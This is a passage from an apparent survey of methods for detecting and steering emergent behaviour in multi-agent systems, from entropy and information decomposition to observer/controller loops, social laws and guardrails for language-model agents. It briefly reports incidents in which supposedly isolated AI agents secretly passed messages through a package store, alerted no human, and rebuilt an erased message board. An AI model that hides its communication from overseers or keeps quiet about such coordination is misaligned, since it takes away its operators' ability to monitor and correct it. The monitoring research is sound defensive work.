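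Pooling greatly reduces false alarms if the agents' errors are independent. Suppose each of 20 cars wrongly detects a change in one check out of 20. Six or more of them would be wrong together in only about one check in 3,000. As with a majority vote, pooling does not reduce errors that the agents share. A sudden rainstorm might change how every driver responds to the car in front, and the cars would report emergence although the cause was the weather.

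In a doctoral thesis also called *Decentralised detection of emergence in complex adaptive systems*, O'Toole (2016) tested DETect on simulations of flocking birds, of pedestrians walking in opposite directions, and of road traffic. The agents detected when the pattern formed in all three simulations, but detected when it disappeared only among the pedestrians and the cars. An operator who relied on DETect might therefore never learn that a flock had broken up.

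*A Hierarchical Framework with Spatio-Temporal Consistency Learning for Emergence Detection* (Chen, Du and Wang, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in DETect. It counts the agents' alarms regardless of location, so 50 alarms along one road count the same as 50 scattered over a city. It also assumes that the relationship between an agent and its neighbours is linear, which is often untrue. For instance, a car's speed stops rising with the gap ahead once the driver reaches the speed limit.

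In Chen and colleagues' design, a small neural network on each agent learns what the agent's relationship to its neighbours normally looks like. The agent passes on only one number between 0 and 1, which rates how strong the signs of a change are. Regional monitors combine these numbers, and a global monitor looks for changes in the pattern across regions. The networks learn from unlabelled recordings, so they don't need labelled examples of emergence. The system detected changes more accurately than DETect on three simulated datasets. To decide whether to raise an alarm, it compares each time step with the ones before and after, so it can't confirm a change until one step later.

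Both designs depend on agents reporting what they notice. Cars have no goals that conflict with reporting a traffic jam, but language-model agents may have goals that conflict with reporting. None of the agents in the July attack alerted a human.

### The whole minus its parts

Entropy and DETect detect signs of a pattern, but neither checks whether interaction produced it. Kubik's 2003 method checks this directly by comparing the states that agents reach together with those they would reach alone. Kubik represents each agent as a grammar, a set of rules for rewriting symbols, and the surroundings as a shared tape on which all the agents write. The set *L*whole contains every state that appears on the tape when the agents interact. The set *L*sum contains every combination of what the agents write when each has the tape to itself. The emergent states are those in *L*whole but not in *L*sum.

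Suppose two robots enter a narrow corridor from opposite ends. Alone, each would drive through without stopping, so both robots are moving in every combination of their separate behaviours. Together, they meet in the middle and stop. The state with two stopped robots is in *L*whole but not in *L*sum, so the method finds the deadlock without anyone having to describe it in advance. This is a major advantage over entropy, which requires someone to choose the right attribute first.

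*L*sum is hard to compute because it is so large. Szabo and Teo's formula gives up to *c*ⁿ × *s*ⁿ combinations for *n* robots that can move anywhere on a grid of *c* cells and have *s* possible internal states each. For ten robots with two internal states on a ten-by-ten grid, that is about 10²³. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than three million years, and each additional robot would multiply the time by 200. Many of the combinations are also impossible, such as those with two robots in the same place. *L*whole is easier to obtain because one can simulate the society and record each new state until a state repeats. But a language-model team may never return to exactly the same state, so the simulation may have no clear stopping point.

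Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, avoid calculating *L*sum by keeping only the states in which agents interact strongly. One of their measures adds up each agent's distance *D* to its nearest neighbour and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 1:

1 − (*D* − *D*min) / (*D*max − *D*min)

If the distances in a small flock add up to 40 metres, and the total could range from 8 to 200 metres, the degree of interaction is 1 − 32/192, or 0.83. Another version of the measure counts interactions, and a third compares the interaction network with those of systems known to show emergence.

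These shortcuts make the method usable but weaken its conclusions. Birds that squeeze through a narrow gap are close together even if they ignore one another, so a measure based on distance could mistake this for coordination. It would also miss one of the best-known forms of coordination, in which ants follow an old trail, because they may be far from the ants that laid it. Even the full method produces only a list of states. Szabo and Teo stress that a pattern such as flocking consists of several of these states in sequence, and someone still has to recognise the pattern and decide whether it is harmful.

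### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Another way to compare the whole with its parts is to measure how well each predicts an outcome. In the example with the three private bits, the agents held the answer only jointly, which is pure synergy. Most real cases mix synergy with other kinds of information, which partial information decomposition is designed to separate.

Suppose a safe opens only if two people both turn their keys, and each turns theirs half the time, independently of the other. The safe opens a quarter of the time, which makes the outcome uncertain by 0.81 bits. If we learn what one person did, 0.31 bits of that uncertainty disappear. If we learn what both did, all 0.81 bits disappear. The decomposition divides this total into four parts:

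total information = redundant + unique to the first person + unique to the second + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either person. We know the total and what each person reveals alone, which gives three equations for four unknowns, so we need another rule. A common rule sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts. Here the redundant part is 0.31 bits, which leaves nothing unique to either person, so the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy.

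### A number-guessing game for ten agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, by Christoph Riedl, applies this idea to groups of ten language-model agents. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know the group's size. They learn only whether the group's total was too high or too low.

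Agents that all reason the same way usually fail. If the target is 73 and all ten agents pick 7, the total is 70. If they all then switch to 8, the total is 80, and they can go back and forth indefinitely. To reach 73, the agents have to pick different numbers, for example with three picking 8 and seven picking 7.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The plain version explained the game and recommended guessing the middle of the remaining range. The second added a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added a request to think about what the others might guess, a kind of reasoning psychologists call theory of mind.

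| Instructions | Groups with significant synergy between pairs | Differences between agents | Do three agents' guesses predict the group's next error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | Mostly random variation | No |
| Persona | 44% | Stable individual habits | No |
| Persona and thinking about others | 18% | Stable and complementary roles | Yes |

The third set of instructions clearly changed how the agents coordinated. But it also told them to consider what roles the others might be playing and to complement the group, so Riedl had partly asked for complementary roles. The instructions did not specify which agent would guess high and which low. These groups also had the least synergy between pairs. Their guesses predicted the group's error mainly because the agents aligned with the same feedback, and a third agent's guess added almost no information beyond the best pair's guesses.

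Better coordination did not significantly change how often groups of GPT-4.1 agents found the target. In a regression, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the two together did. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need both different roles and a shared direction. The third set of instructions may have improved success by increasing synergy, but the estimated effect fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). The experiment is about detecting coordination, and Riedl didn't test whether a group does better than one agent.

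Another of Riedl's tests is closer to what an operator might run, because it uses one number for the whole group. It takes the information that the group's present error provides about its next error, then subtracts the information that each agent's present guess provides about that next error. A positive result is a sign of synergy. A negative result proves little, because the test can subtract the same information many times. If ten agents all provide the same 0.1 bits, the test subtracts a full bit.

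Riedl recalculated the scores on shuffled data to separate real coordination from coincidence. Shuffling the rounds breaks the connection between one moment and the next, and swapping guesses among the agents removes their individual roles. Only 3.5% of groups passed the whole-group test at the 5% significance level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, which gave a highly significant result, so an operator with only one team would usually have learned nothing from the test.

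The results for pairs also depend on how the data are analysed. In the main analysis, Riedl sorted each agent's guesses into two ranges. With three ranges and a correction for trends over time, only the groups that thought about others failed the test for synergy. Those same groups were the only ones to pass when the three-range analysis used a comparison against simple agents that follow a fixed search rule. Riedl considers the second comparison stricter because it removes patterns that uncoordinated agents would also produce. That argument is reasonable, but it is hard to rely on any single version of the analysis when the result reverses so completely.

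Riedl found signs of synergy in other capable models too. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, solved the game in at most 14% of runs and mostly alternated between too high and too low. Qwen3 agents often got stuck reasoning about what the others might do, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

### The case for requiring synergy

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, October 2026) argues that researchers should call a system emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for its task. At present, one researcher may use "synergy" to mean a team's higher score, and another to mean an interaction inside a neural network. Riedl and Rosas argue that without a common criterion, nobody can compare such claims or properly dispute them.

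The criterion is precise, but it excludes some of the clearest examples of emergent behaviour. Across many runs of the naming game, any one agent's letter reveals which letter its group settled on, so the information in the final convention is redundant. Once a group has settled, nothing varies, leaving no information to decompose. Entropy would give the same group the highest possible score. Synergy might appear while the convention forms, but a test that starts too late would miss it. The criterion therefore works better as a test for complementary roles than as a general definition of emergence.

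Riedl and Rosas acknowledge the statistical difficulties. The number of terms in a full decomposition grows from 4 for two agents to 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. For six agents it is almost eight million, so the calculation is impractical. Researchers studying larger groups have to analyse pairs or triplets, as Riedl did, or use a summary that gives only the balance between synergy and redundancy. An analysis of pairs cannot find synergy that needs three agents, such as the synergy among the three private bits.

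Researchers also disagree about how to define the parts. For the safe with two keys, the rule described earlier gives 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas apply another definition to the same logical problem and get 0.31 bits. This definition measures how much someone could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either person's action by itself. No single definition can have all the properties researchers want, because some of them contradict one another.

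Random data usually appear to contain some information, especially in short records. In Riedl's analysis of pairs, two agents have four possible joint states now and four in the next round. For unrelated agents, a standard approximation gives 9 / (2*N* ln 2) bits of false information after *N* rounds, or roughly 0.65 bits after ten rounds and 0.065 after a hundred. Corrections exist, but synergy is calculated by subtracting several uncertain estimates, so their errors add up.

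Riedl and Rosas therefore ask researchers to report every choice that could affect the result, including what they counted as a part, which outcome they used and how far ahead they predicted. Researchers should also compare the result with suitably shuffled data, repeat the analysis with a second definition of redundancy, and check that their software recovers known answers on simple logical problems. Even then, recorded behaviour alone does not establish what caused the synergy. To establish the cause, researchers have to change something at random, as Riedl did with the instructions.

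### Choosing a detector

| Method | What someone has to observe | Cost | When the result is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | One chosen attribute of every agent | Very low | At every time step |
| Hellinger distance | Several attributes of every agent, now and earlier | High with many attributes | At every time step, if the computer keeps up |
| DETect | Each agent's own surroundings | Moderate, divided among the agents | Once enough agents have noticed a change |
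| Whole minus parts | All states, together and separately | Exponential in the number of agents | Usually too late |
| Degree of interaction | Distances or contacts between agents | Moderate | At every time step |
| Information decomposition | Many rounds of behaviour, and an outcome | High, and impractical in full for six or more agents | After many rounds, often many runs |

None of these methods distinguishes beneficial from disruptive emergence. Information decomposition comes closest, because the outcome it analyses can be a measure of success, such as the group's error in the guessing game. But synergy about the error means only that the agents jointly determine it, and they might jointly make it worse. An operator has to measure separately how well the system meets its goal. For the taxis, that could mean tracking waiting times alongside entropy and treating a cluster as a problem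 only when passengers wait longer.

A live system can use a measure that needs little computation to raise the alarm, then a more demanding one to investigate. But even the first measure has to suit the pattern it is meant to detect. In the July incident, 53 supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages within three hours of the first message. Suppose 20,000 agents were running, and a monitor calculated the entropy of one attribute, whether an agent had posted a message. Before the first message, every agent had the same value, so the relative emergence was 1. Three hours later it would have fallen to about 0.97, which looks like a slight loss of order. A simple count of the agents that had posted would have risen from 0 to 53 when it should have stayed at 0. But someone would first have had to realise that agents could leave messages in a store of software packages.

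## How can an observer and a controller steer emergent behaviour?

An alarm prevents harm only if something acts on it. An observer/controller therefore pairs an observer, which measures the state of a self-organising system, with a controller, which intervenes when that state is bad. German engineers developed the most detailed version of this design in the 2000s. Their main test was a simulation of caged chickens that peck one another to death.

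### From the B-brain to organic computing

Minsky describes a simple version of the idea in *B-BRAINS*, another section of *The Society of Mind*. He imagines a brain in two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world, while the B-brain senses and influences what happens inside the A-brain. If A appears to be repeating itself, B makes it do something else. If A gets lost in detail, B makes it take a higher-level view. B can also make A remember something that B considers good.

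Some of these interventions require no knowledge of the outside world. B could notice that A had tried the same movement five times without knowing that A was building a tower. But to decide that A did something good, B needs a standard to judge it by.

In the early 2000s, IBM started an initiative to design computer systems that observe and manage themselves. It called this autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that regulates the body without conscious effort. Large computer installations had become too complex for even skilled staff to configure and repair by hand. As Richter explains, IBM's solution was to attach a program called an autonomic manager to each resource, such as a database. The manager monitors the resource, analyses the data, plans a change if one is necessary, and executes it. Managers can supervise other managers, and the top manager works from business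 goals that people set.

Organic computing applied similar ideas to cars, factories and other systems made of many interacting devices. The term came out of a 2002 workshop, and the German Research Foundation funded a programme on the subject from 2005 to 2011. In 2009 the programme had 18 projects and a budget of about €2 million a year. The systems run on ordinary silicon chips and are called "organic" because they adapt. *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing* (Richter, Mnif and colleagues, 2006) argues that designers can't specify what every component should do in every situation, so they have to leave the components some freedom.

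That freedom causes a problem. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Organic Computing* (2006), researchers at a January 2006 seminar on "controlled emergence" saw a possible contradiction between emergent processes, which produce unexpected results when they run freely, and engineering, which has to guarantee the desired behaviour and avoid side effects. The observer/controller was the programme's main attempt to reconcile the two.

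### The observer/controller loop

In Richter's version, the agents must be able to keep working if someone switches off the observer and the controller, though they may work less well. Suppose the eight self-driving taxis from the earlier example tend to crowd into one zone. The loop would work as follows:

1. **Monitor:** The observer records every taxi's position at regular intervals.
2. **Pre-process:** It selects the relevant data and derives further values, such as speed from successive positions.
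3. **Analyse:** It reduces the data to a few numbers that describe the whole system, such as the entropy-based measure of order.
4. **Predict:** It extends the taxis' paths to estimate whether a cluster is about to form.
5. **Aggregate:** It smooths out brief fluctuations and sends a summary to the controller.
6. **Act:** The controller compares the summary with its rules and chooses the action with the best rating for that situation, which may be to do nothing.
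7. **Learn:** After a delay, it checks the new state against the goal and raises or lowers the rule's rating.
8. **Simulate:** If no rule fits, it tries possible actions in a simulation and adds the best one to its rules.

The delay in step 7 keeps the controller from overreacting. If the controller told three taxis to leave the crowded zone and checked again ten seconds later, all three would still be there. It might then send three more away and leave the zone almost empty.

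The controller can also change what the observer measures. Collecting full data on every agent may take too much bandwidth or energy, so the observer can monitor the system coarsely and gather more detail where the controller needs it.

Learning and simulation compensate for each other's weaknesses. A simulation keeps bad experiments off the real system, but it always leaves something out, so the action that works best in simulation may not be the best in reality. Learning from real outcomes can correct small differences between the two, but if the differences are large, someone has to update the simulation.

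### One controller or many

A single central observer/controller monitors the whole system, but it can't direct each agent individually when there are too many. In a distributed version, each agent has its own observer and controller, which react to local conditions. Layered versions combine the two by giving each group of agents its own observer and controller and adding a higher-level pair to steer the groups. Richter compares this to a company in which senior managers don't deal with low-level decisions.

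A central controller doesn't always outperform distributed ones, even when it has more information. Richter describes an experiment in which agents had to share resources under four levels of conflict. The researchers expected the central version to do at least as well as the distributed one at every level, but it did better only when there was little conflict. As conflict increased, the distributed version became more efficient, even though each of its controllers had a limited view. The researchers suggested building both into one system and switching between them.

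### Three levers

Richter identifies three things a controller can change to influence a macro-level pattern: the agents' rules, the links between agents, and their environment.

Changing a rule is the most direct method. For example, a controller could reprogram the taxis to accept passengers from further away. This works only if the controller has access to the agents' programs and knows how the change will affect the society as a whole.

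Changing the links means changing which agents can sense or contact one another. OpenAI did this when it erased a message board its agents used, although new agents soon built another. Adding or removing agents also changes who interacts with whom. In *Emergent Control*, Dittrich and Kreyssig (2011) used the number of agents to control how many clusters form in a simulated population of numbers. At every step, the program picks three members at random and finds the one furthest from the average of the three. It then copies that number with a small random change and replaces a random member with the copy. Because unusual numbers get copied, the population splits into clusters, and the number of clusters depends on the population's size. They had no formula for this relationship, so they ran the simulation at many sizes and used the results to look up the size that gives the desired number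 of clusters.

A controller can change the environment without altering the agents or their links, but this works only if the agents can sense the change. For example, each lift in a building may follow a sensible rule: stop at the nearest call in its direction of travel, and turn round only when no requests remain ahead. Together, the lifts tend to bunch up and serve passengers like one very large lift, which increases waiting times. Researchers built a controller that hides some calls from a lift that has fallen behind, so that it skips those floors and catches up while still following the same rule. Richter reports that this significantly improved the system's performance.

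### Forty chickens in a cage

Hens crowded together in cages often peck at a wounded bird until it dies, and a flock can lose up to half its birds this way. Richter tested the observer/controller on a simulation of this behaviour because the chickens are like simple robots that follow local rules and together do something harmful.

Forty chickens move around a grid of 30 by 30 squares. A healthy chicken wanders at random until it perceives a wounded one within 15 squares, then chases and pecks it. It also follows chickens that are chasing, so a crowd forms quickly, although no rule specifies one. The victim starts with 70 to 80 units of energy, loses one for every peck, and regains one per time step, or "tick", if no chicken pecks it. When it dies, the crowd disperses and a new chicken takes its place. Without a controller, 336 chickens died in 10,000 ticks, or about one every 30 ticks.

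The observer records roughly what a camera above the cage would. It collects the chickens' positions and headings and the number of deaths, but it can't measure how much energy a chicken has left. It then calculates how ordered the flock is by column, by row and by heading.

The controller acts through the environment by making a noise at the centre of the flock. A louder noise covers a larger area. Chickens in that area run away and ignore the wounded bird for five ticks after leaving it, which gives the bird a chance to escape and recover. However, the noise also drains the energy of every chicken it reaches, so it can kill chickens if it is too loud or lasts too long.

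### When to make a noise

Richter first tested fixed rules, which make the same noise whenever order rises above certain thresholds. He tried 648 combinations of thresholds, intensity and duration, with 20 runs of 10,000 ticks each. The best rule made a noise of intensity 50 for five ticks whenever order by column and by row both reached 0.2, or order by heading reached 0.3. It reduced deaths by 73%, from 336 to 91.

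Timing mattered a great deal. The next table shows deaths per 10,000 ticks when only the column threshold and the intensity change:

| Column threshold | Intensity 20 | Intensity 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 179 | 114 |
| 0.2 | 177 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 169 | 215 |
| 0.4 | 223 | 312 |
| 0.5 | 241 | 341 |
| 0.6 | 241 | 351 |

Loud noise worked best when the controller used it early. With a threshold of 0.6, the same noise led to more deaths than no control, probably because by then the victim was already weak and surrounded by a dense crowd. A quieter noise saved fewer chickens when used early but did less damage when used late. A controller that varied its response should therefore do better than any single rule.

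### Learning from dead chickens

To test whether a controller could learn such responses, Richter used a learning classifier system, a collection of rules that each link a range of situations to an action and a predicted reward. For example, one rule applied when order was between 0.28 and 0.38 by column and by row, and between 0.77 and 0.87 by heading. Its action was a noise of intensity 20 for five ticks, with a predicted reward of 40.

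The controller starts with no rules. When it meets an unfamiliar situation, it creates a rule for each available action. It then alternates between using the best-rated rule and trying others at random. In the main runs, the reward was 40 points minus 10 for each chicken that died during the action, with a minimum of zero. The controller had 15 actions, each combining one of five durations with an intensity of 0 (silence), 10 or 20.

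Deaths fell from 23 in the first 1,000 ticks to about 12 per 1,000 by the end of a million ticks. Somewhere between 5,000 and 7,500 ticks, the learner overtook the best fixed rule with the same choice of noises.

| Controller | Deaths per 1,000 ticks | Length of run in ticks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 10,000 |
| Best fixed rule with intensity up to 20 | 17.7 | 1,000,000 |
| Learning with 15 actions | 12.2 | 1,000,000 |
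| Best fixed rule overall | 9.1 | 10,000 |
| Learning only above set thresholds | 8.1 | 10,000 |

The best fixed rule overall did better than the main learner because it used a noise of intensity 50, which the learner didn't have. Richter had limited the choice of actions to make learning possible, which excluded this most effective response. With more than 39 actions, including louder noises, deaths did not fall within a million ticks, and in some cases they rose.

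Learning worked best when the designer set thresholds for when to intervene and the controller learned only which noise to make. With the best thresholds, 80.8 chickens died in 10,000 ticks, compared with 91 under the best fixed rule. The difference is about three times its standard error, but both figures are probably slightly too low because each is the lowest of many results. Richter considers it unfair to compare this version with the controller that had to learn when to intervene, since good thresholds take a lot of work to find.

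Finding the fixed rule also took a long search. Testing 648 combinations took about 130 million ticks, while a single learning run took one million. Nobody could carry out such a search on live chickens, so a designer would need a good simulation before choosing the rule. The learner could in principle start in a real cage, but more than 12,000 chickens would die during a million ticks.

The learner seems to have been less noisy than one of the figures suggests. Richter counts about 140 interventions per 1,000 ticks by the end of the run, more than twice as many as under the fixed rule with similar noises. But the learner starts a new action as soon as the last one ends, and an action lasts about seven ticks on average, so 140 actions fill nearly all 1,000 ticks. The count therefore appears to include silent actions.

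Richter also tried to speed up learning by splitting the task. In one version, one learner chose the noise's duration and another chose its intensity. This pair learned more slowly at first, because the right duration depends on the intensity. In another version, each of three learners saw only one of the three measures of order, and the controller averaged the noises they proposed. This version did better than the single learner from the start, though both ended at nearly the same level.

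Testing actions in simulation first reduced deaths by only one or two per 1,000 ticks, even though the simulation was an exact copy of the cage. One reason is that the controller tried each new action only once, and one trial was a poor guide to the next case because the same order values can describe a flock with a healthy victim or a dying one. Later experience also soon replaced the initial ratings.

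### Traffic lights that adapt

Simulation matters more in organic traffic control, another project in the programme, because random signal settings should not be tested on real drivers. Richter describes a design in which every junction has its own observer/controller. An ordinary traffic-light controller runs the signals and can make small changes to their timing. The observer measures how many vehicles arrive from each direction, and a learning classifier system chooses the signal settings for that level of traffic.

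Suppose a junction has a rule for 400 to 600 cars an hour from the north, and 650 arrive. The controller copies the closest rule, widens the copy's range to include 650, slightly lowers its predicted value, and uses it immediately. Drivers get a reasonable setting without waiting for a better one.

If the controller has to stretch the rule too far, it also sends the new situation to a traffic simulator, where an evolutionary algorithm generates many settings and keeps improving the best ones. The simulator lets traffic build up before measuring results such as the average waiting time or the number of stops. The best setting becomes a new rule for the next time a similar number of cars arrives.

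This division suits traffic well because a poor but safe response is available at once, and the search for a better one can take longer. But Richter's account gives no waiting times, so a city can't use it to estimate how much this design would improve on conventional signals.

### Can a system be both controlled and free?

Self-organisation is useful because agents can respond to situations that nobody planned for. A controller that corrected every deviation would remove this advantage, and Richter concedes that "controlled self-organisation" may be a contradiction in terms. Under the programme's approach, the controller should guide the agents and intervene only when the system leaves an acceptable range. In the cage, it never tells a chicken where to go. Mnif, Richter and colleagues point out in *Measurement and Control of Self-organised Behaviour in Robot Swarms* (2007) that the same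 freedom can produce both good and bad emergent behaviour, so designers can't simply remove it.

The chickens are a poor test of this reply. Their clusters do nothing useful, so the experiment can't show whether a controller would suppress beneficial emergence along with the harmful kind. The lifts are a better test because each lift's rule usually serves passengers well, and the controller has to prevent bunching without making the service worse.

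Dittrich and Kreyssig propose emergent control, which needs no observer of the whole system. The designer translates a goal for the whole into local rules, and the agents reach the goal by following them. They compared this with ordinary feedback control on a grid of 10,000 cells, where the goal was for 2,500 cells to contain a molecule. Under emergent control, each cell filled or emptied at random with set probabilities. Under feedback control, a central controller counted the molecules in 8,300 cells and added or removed some at one edge, from which they spread across the grid.

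Emergent control reached the target almost at once. Feedback control took at least 20 steps and then kept swinging above and below the target, because molecules added at the edge took time to reach the cells where the controller counted them. When the target rose to 5,000, the swings became larger. But emergent control needed far more additions and removals. The difference in total effort is smaller than this suggests, because the comparison leaves out the work of counting and spreading the molecules, which only feedback control requires. Emergent control also depends on finding local rules that produce the desired result, and there is no general method for that.

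### Who decides what counts as harm?

An observer/controller can only pursue a goal that someone has given it. Richter knew in advance that dead chickens were bad and that crowding led to deaths, so he could choose suitable measurements and rewards. The controller was not set up to react if the chickens started to starve. He acknowledges that noise does other harm, since frightened chickens can't eat, but the reward in the main runs depended only on deaths, so noise that killed no chickens did not lower it.

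The programme's researchers reply that people are supposed to set the goals, and that users should be able to monitor an organic system and override it, especially when it does something unexpected. This makes clear who is in charge, but it doesn't help users notice a harm they never thought to measure. An observer like Minsky's B-brain can partly solve this by looking for general signs of trouble, such as endless repetition, without knowing the agents' goals. Someone would still have to judge whether the repetition was harmful.

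### Learning about rare events

The chicken controller learned from a problem that occurred all the time. In a million ticks, it took roughly 140,000 actions. If a dangerous situation arose only once in 10,000 actions, the controller would meet it about 14 times, which is too few to try each of its 15 actions even once. By the time it had learned a good response, the worst damage might already have happened.

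The programme's main answer to rare situations is simulation, which can repeat them as often as necessary. The weak result in the cage is only slight evidence against this approach, because the controller there had plenty of real experience to learn from. But a simulator can only reproduce events that someone has thought to include, and it needs an accurate model of how the agents will react.

Richter's best result suggests another option, in which designers specify when to intervene and the controller learns the details. For a rare emergency, designers could also specify the response. For example, a junction's controller might learn its rush-hour timings from experience, but it should have a fixed rule for an approaching ambulance from the first day.

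## Can rules, incentives and monitors inside the society keep it in order?

An observer/controller needs somebody with the authority to watch and steer the whole system. If a society's agents belong to different owners, it may be that nobody has that authority. Order then has to come from rules the agents follow, rewards that make good behaviour worthwhile, or agents that check on one another.

### Traffic laws for robots

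In the early 1990s, a project at Stanford aimed to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed separately by members of the department. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) asked how such robots could share their space. A single programmer in charge of all the robots would have to revise every program whenever a robot joined or left. Robots that negotiated at every encounter might spend nearly all their time negotiating. But if every robot keeps to the right of the path, head-on collisions can't happen and the robots don't need to negotiate. Shoham and Tennenholtz call such a rule a social law. Each programmer gives up some options and in return can rely on the other robots to follow the same rule.

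Social laws can provably prevent collisions between robots on a grid of *n* by *n* squares, where a collision means two robots on the same square. Under the simplest law, every robot keeps moving along the same winding route through all the squares. This works even if the robots have no sensors, but a robot may need about *n*² steps to reach a nearby square.

A better law works only if robots can detect others one square away. Widely spaced rows and columns serve as one-way roads, and the robot that reaches a junction first goes first. Robots follow a fixed pattern in the blocks between the roads. If there are no more than about √*n* robots, a trip that takes *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n* steps on a large shared one. On a grid 10,000 squares wide, a trip of 10,000 steps would take at most about 30,000, compared with up to 100 million under the winding route.

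A social law is a set of pairs (*a*, *φ*), each forbidding action *a* whenever condition *φ* holds. A law is useful if every agent can get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. A stricter law makes other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer ways to reach its goals. Finding a useful law is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. But designers only have to do this once, and Shoham and Tennenholtz identified conditions under which it becomes much easier.

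The guarantees of a social law hold only if every agent obeys it. Tennenholtz (1998) therefore studied stable social laws, which no rational agent would break. Keeping to the right is stable because a robot that switches to the left while the others keep right is likely to crash. A law against taking goods without paying isn't stable unless somebody enforces it.

### Institutions that check messages

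Electronic institutions enforce rules on agents whose programs the operator can't inspect. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues describe one design in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*. Agents interact in "scenes", such as an auction or a payment, and the designer lists the messages they may send at each stage of a scene. Every message passes through an agent called a governor, which forwards it only if it is on the list. For example, a bid sent after the auction has closed doesn't reach the auctioneer.

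Aldewereld and colleagues wanted to give agents more freedom, so they proposed letting some violations happen and then punishing them. The designer rewrites each norm as a condition that a program can check against the record of messages:

- If an agent must not send message *i*, the program records a violation when *i* appears.
- If an agent must send *i* before a deadline, the program records a violation when the deadline passes and no earlier *i* exists.

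The designer also specifies a sanction and a way to repair the damage. In one example, an enforcer agent has to deduct 50 credits from any agent that smokes. Another rule can record a violation when the enforcer fails to do so.

Some violations are easy to detect but hard to put right. The winner of an auction may disconnect without paying, and the institution then has nobody to punish. If it collects a deposit from every agent on entry, it can use that money to pay the seller.

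Norms written in ordinary language are harder to check. An auction house may require buyers to "identify" themselves, but none of its messages is called "identify", so its designers have to declare what counts as identifying, such as giving the manager a certificate that the manager then checks. A rule against age discrimination in allocating donor organs is much harder to check, because discrimination isn't a single action and may be visible only across many decisions.

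Language-model agents add to the problem because they write to one another in ordinary language. A program can check whether an agent paid, but not whether its sales pitch was misleading. Another language model could judge the pitch, but its verdict would be an interpretation and might be wrong.

### Rewards in a computational ecosystem

Even agents that break no rules can produce disorder if they all respond to the same outdated information. Hogg and Huberman studied this in computational ecosystems, where programs compete for resources such as processor time and nobody assigns them. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, set out the model for two resources. Let *f* be the share of agents that use the first resource. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, on average *α* times per unit of time, and picks the resource that seems to pay more.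 The share changes at the rate

d*f*/d*t* = *α*(*ρ* − *f*)

Here *ρ* is the probability that an agent prefers the first resource:

*ρ* = ½ [1 + erf((*G*₁ − *G*₂) / 2*σ*)]

*G*₁ and *G*₂ are the two payoffs, which depend on how many agents use each resource. *σ* is the typical error in an agent's estimate of a payoff, and erf is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.

In the main example, *α* = 1, *σ* = 0.25, *G*₁ = 4 + 7*f* − 5.333*f*² and *G*₂ = 4 + 3*f*. The payoffs are equal when 75% of agents use the first resource. With up-to-date information, the agents settle near 70%, slightly below the ideal because of their errors.

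Now suppose the information arrives late. When the figure is 90%, only 2% of the agents reconsidering choose the first resource. Agents keep leaving after the crowd has gone because the figures are out of date. When the figure falls to 60%, 91% of them choose the first resource, and they overshoot in the other direction. With these numbers, the balance becomes unstable once the information is more than about 0.6 time units old.

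Hogg and Huberman's remedy, introduced in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), rewards agents whose strategies for using information work well. The strategies differ in the age of the information they use. From time to time, an agent picks a strategy again, choosing each one with a probability equal to the share of the total payoff that its users earn. If 10% of agents use a strategy and earn 12% of the payoff, the proportion of agents using it tends to grow.

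Youssefmir and Huberman show the result for 100 strategies, with delays of 5 to 45 time units. At first, 99% of agents used the shortest delay, and their choices swung chaotically. The swings died away after agents began to switch strategies. No strategy had information fresh enough to be stable by itself, but the mixture was stable because agents that react to information of different ages don't all rush to the same resource at once. *Beliefs and Cooperation* describes a similar effect in groups of opportunistic agents, where more diversity or more uncertainty could stop the oscillations whatever the delay.

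The rewards don't keep the system stable permanently. Once the shares are steady, old and new figures are the same, so no strategy has an advantage and the mixture of strategies drifts at random. Occasionally it drifts too far, and the swings return until the rewards restore a stable mixture. These bursts of swings recurred in simulations with 5,000 agents. In smaller simulations, the bursts were shorter but more frequent when agents switched strategies faster.

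Incentives depend on agents responding to payoffs. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) warns that a penalty designed for a perfectly rational seller may not deter a language model, whose behaviour depends heavily on its prompt. An online marketplace also can't observe honesty directly and has to rely on noisy, biased complaints.

### Preventing or punishing crimes in a simulated town

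Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared prevention with punishment among language-model agents. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town in which all ten agents running on a Grok model had died within four days. In the new version, ten agents work, talk and vote, and can also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. All the agents ran on one Grok model while the researchers varied the controls. They did 79 runs in four studies and registered their hypotheses in advance.

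The first three studies tested these controls:

- No control.
- A signed record of every action, which nobody uses.
- Refusal, in which the system rejects all four crimes before they take effect. A variant allows a limited number of each.
- Punishment after a victim or witness reports a crime and the report is proven. In one version, the chance of proof matches police figures from New South Wales, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In the other, the signed record proves every true report.

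Signing actions without using the record made little difference. Those towns had an average of 8.7 crimes per run, compared with 12.3 without any control, and individual runs varied widely. The next two studies compared prevention with punishment, with five runs of each version:

| Control | Where agents could report | Simulated days per run | Crimes in five runs | Reports | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
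| None | Police station | 3 | 191 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, police odds | Police station | 3 | 267 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, signed record | Police station | 3 | 260 | 11 | 11 |
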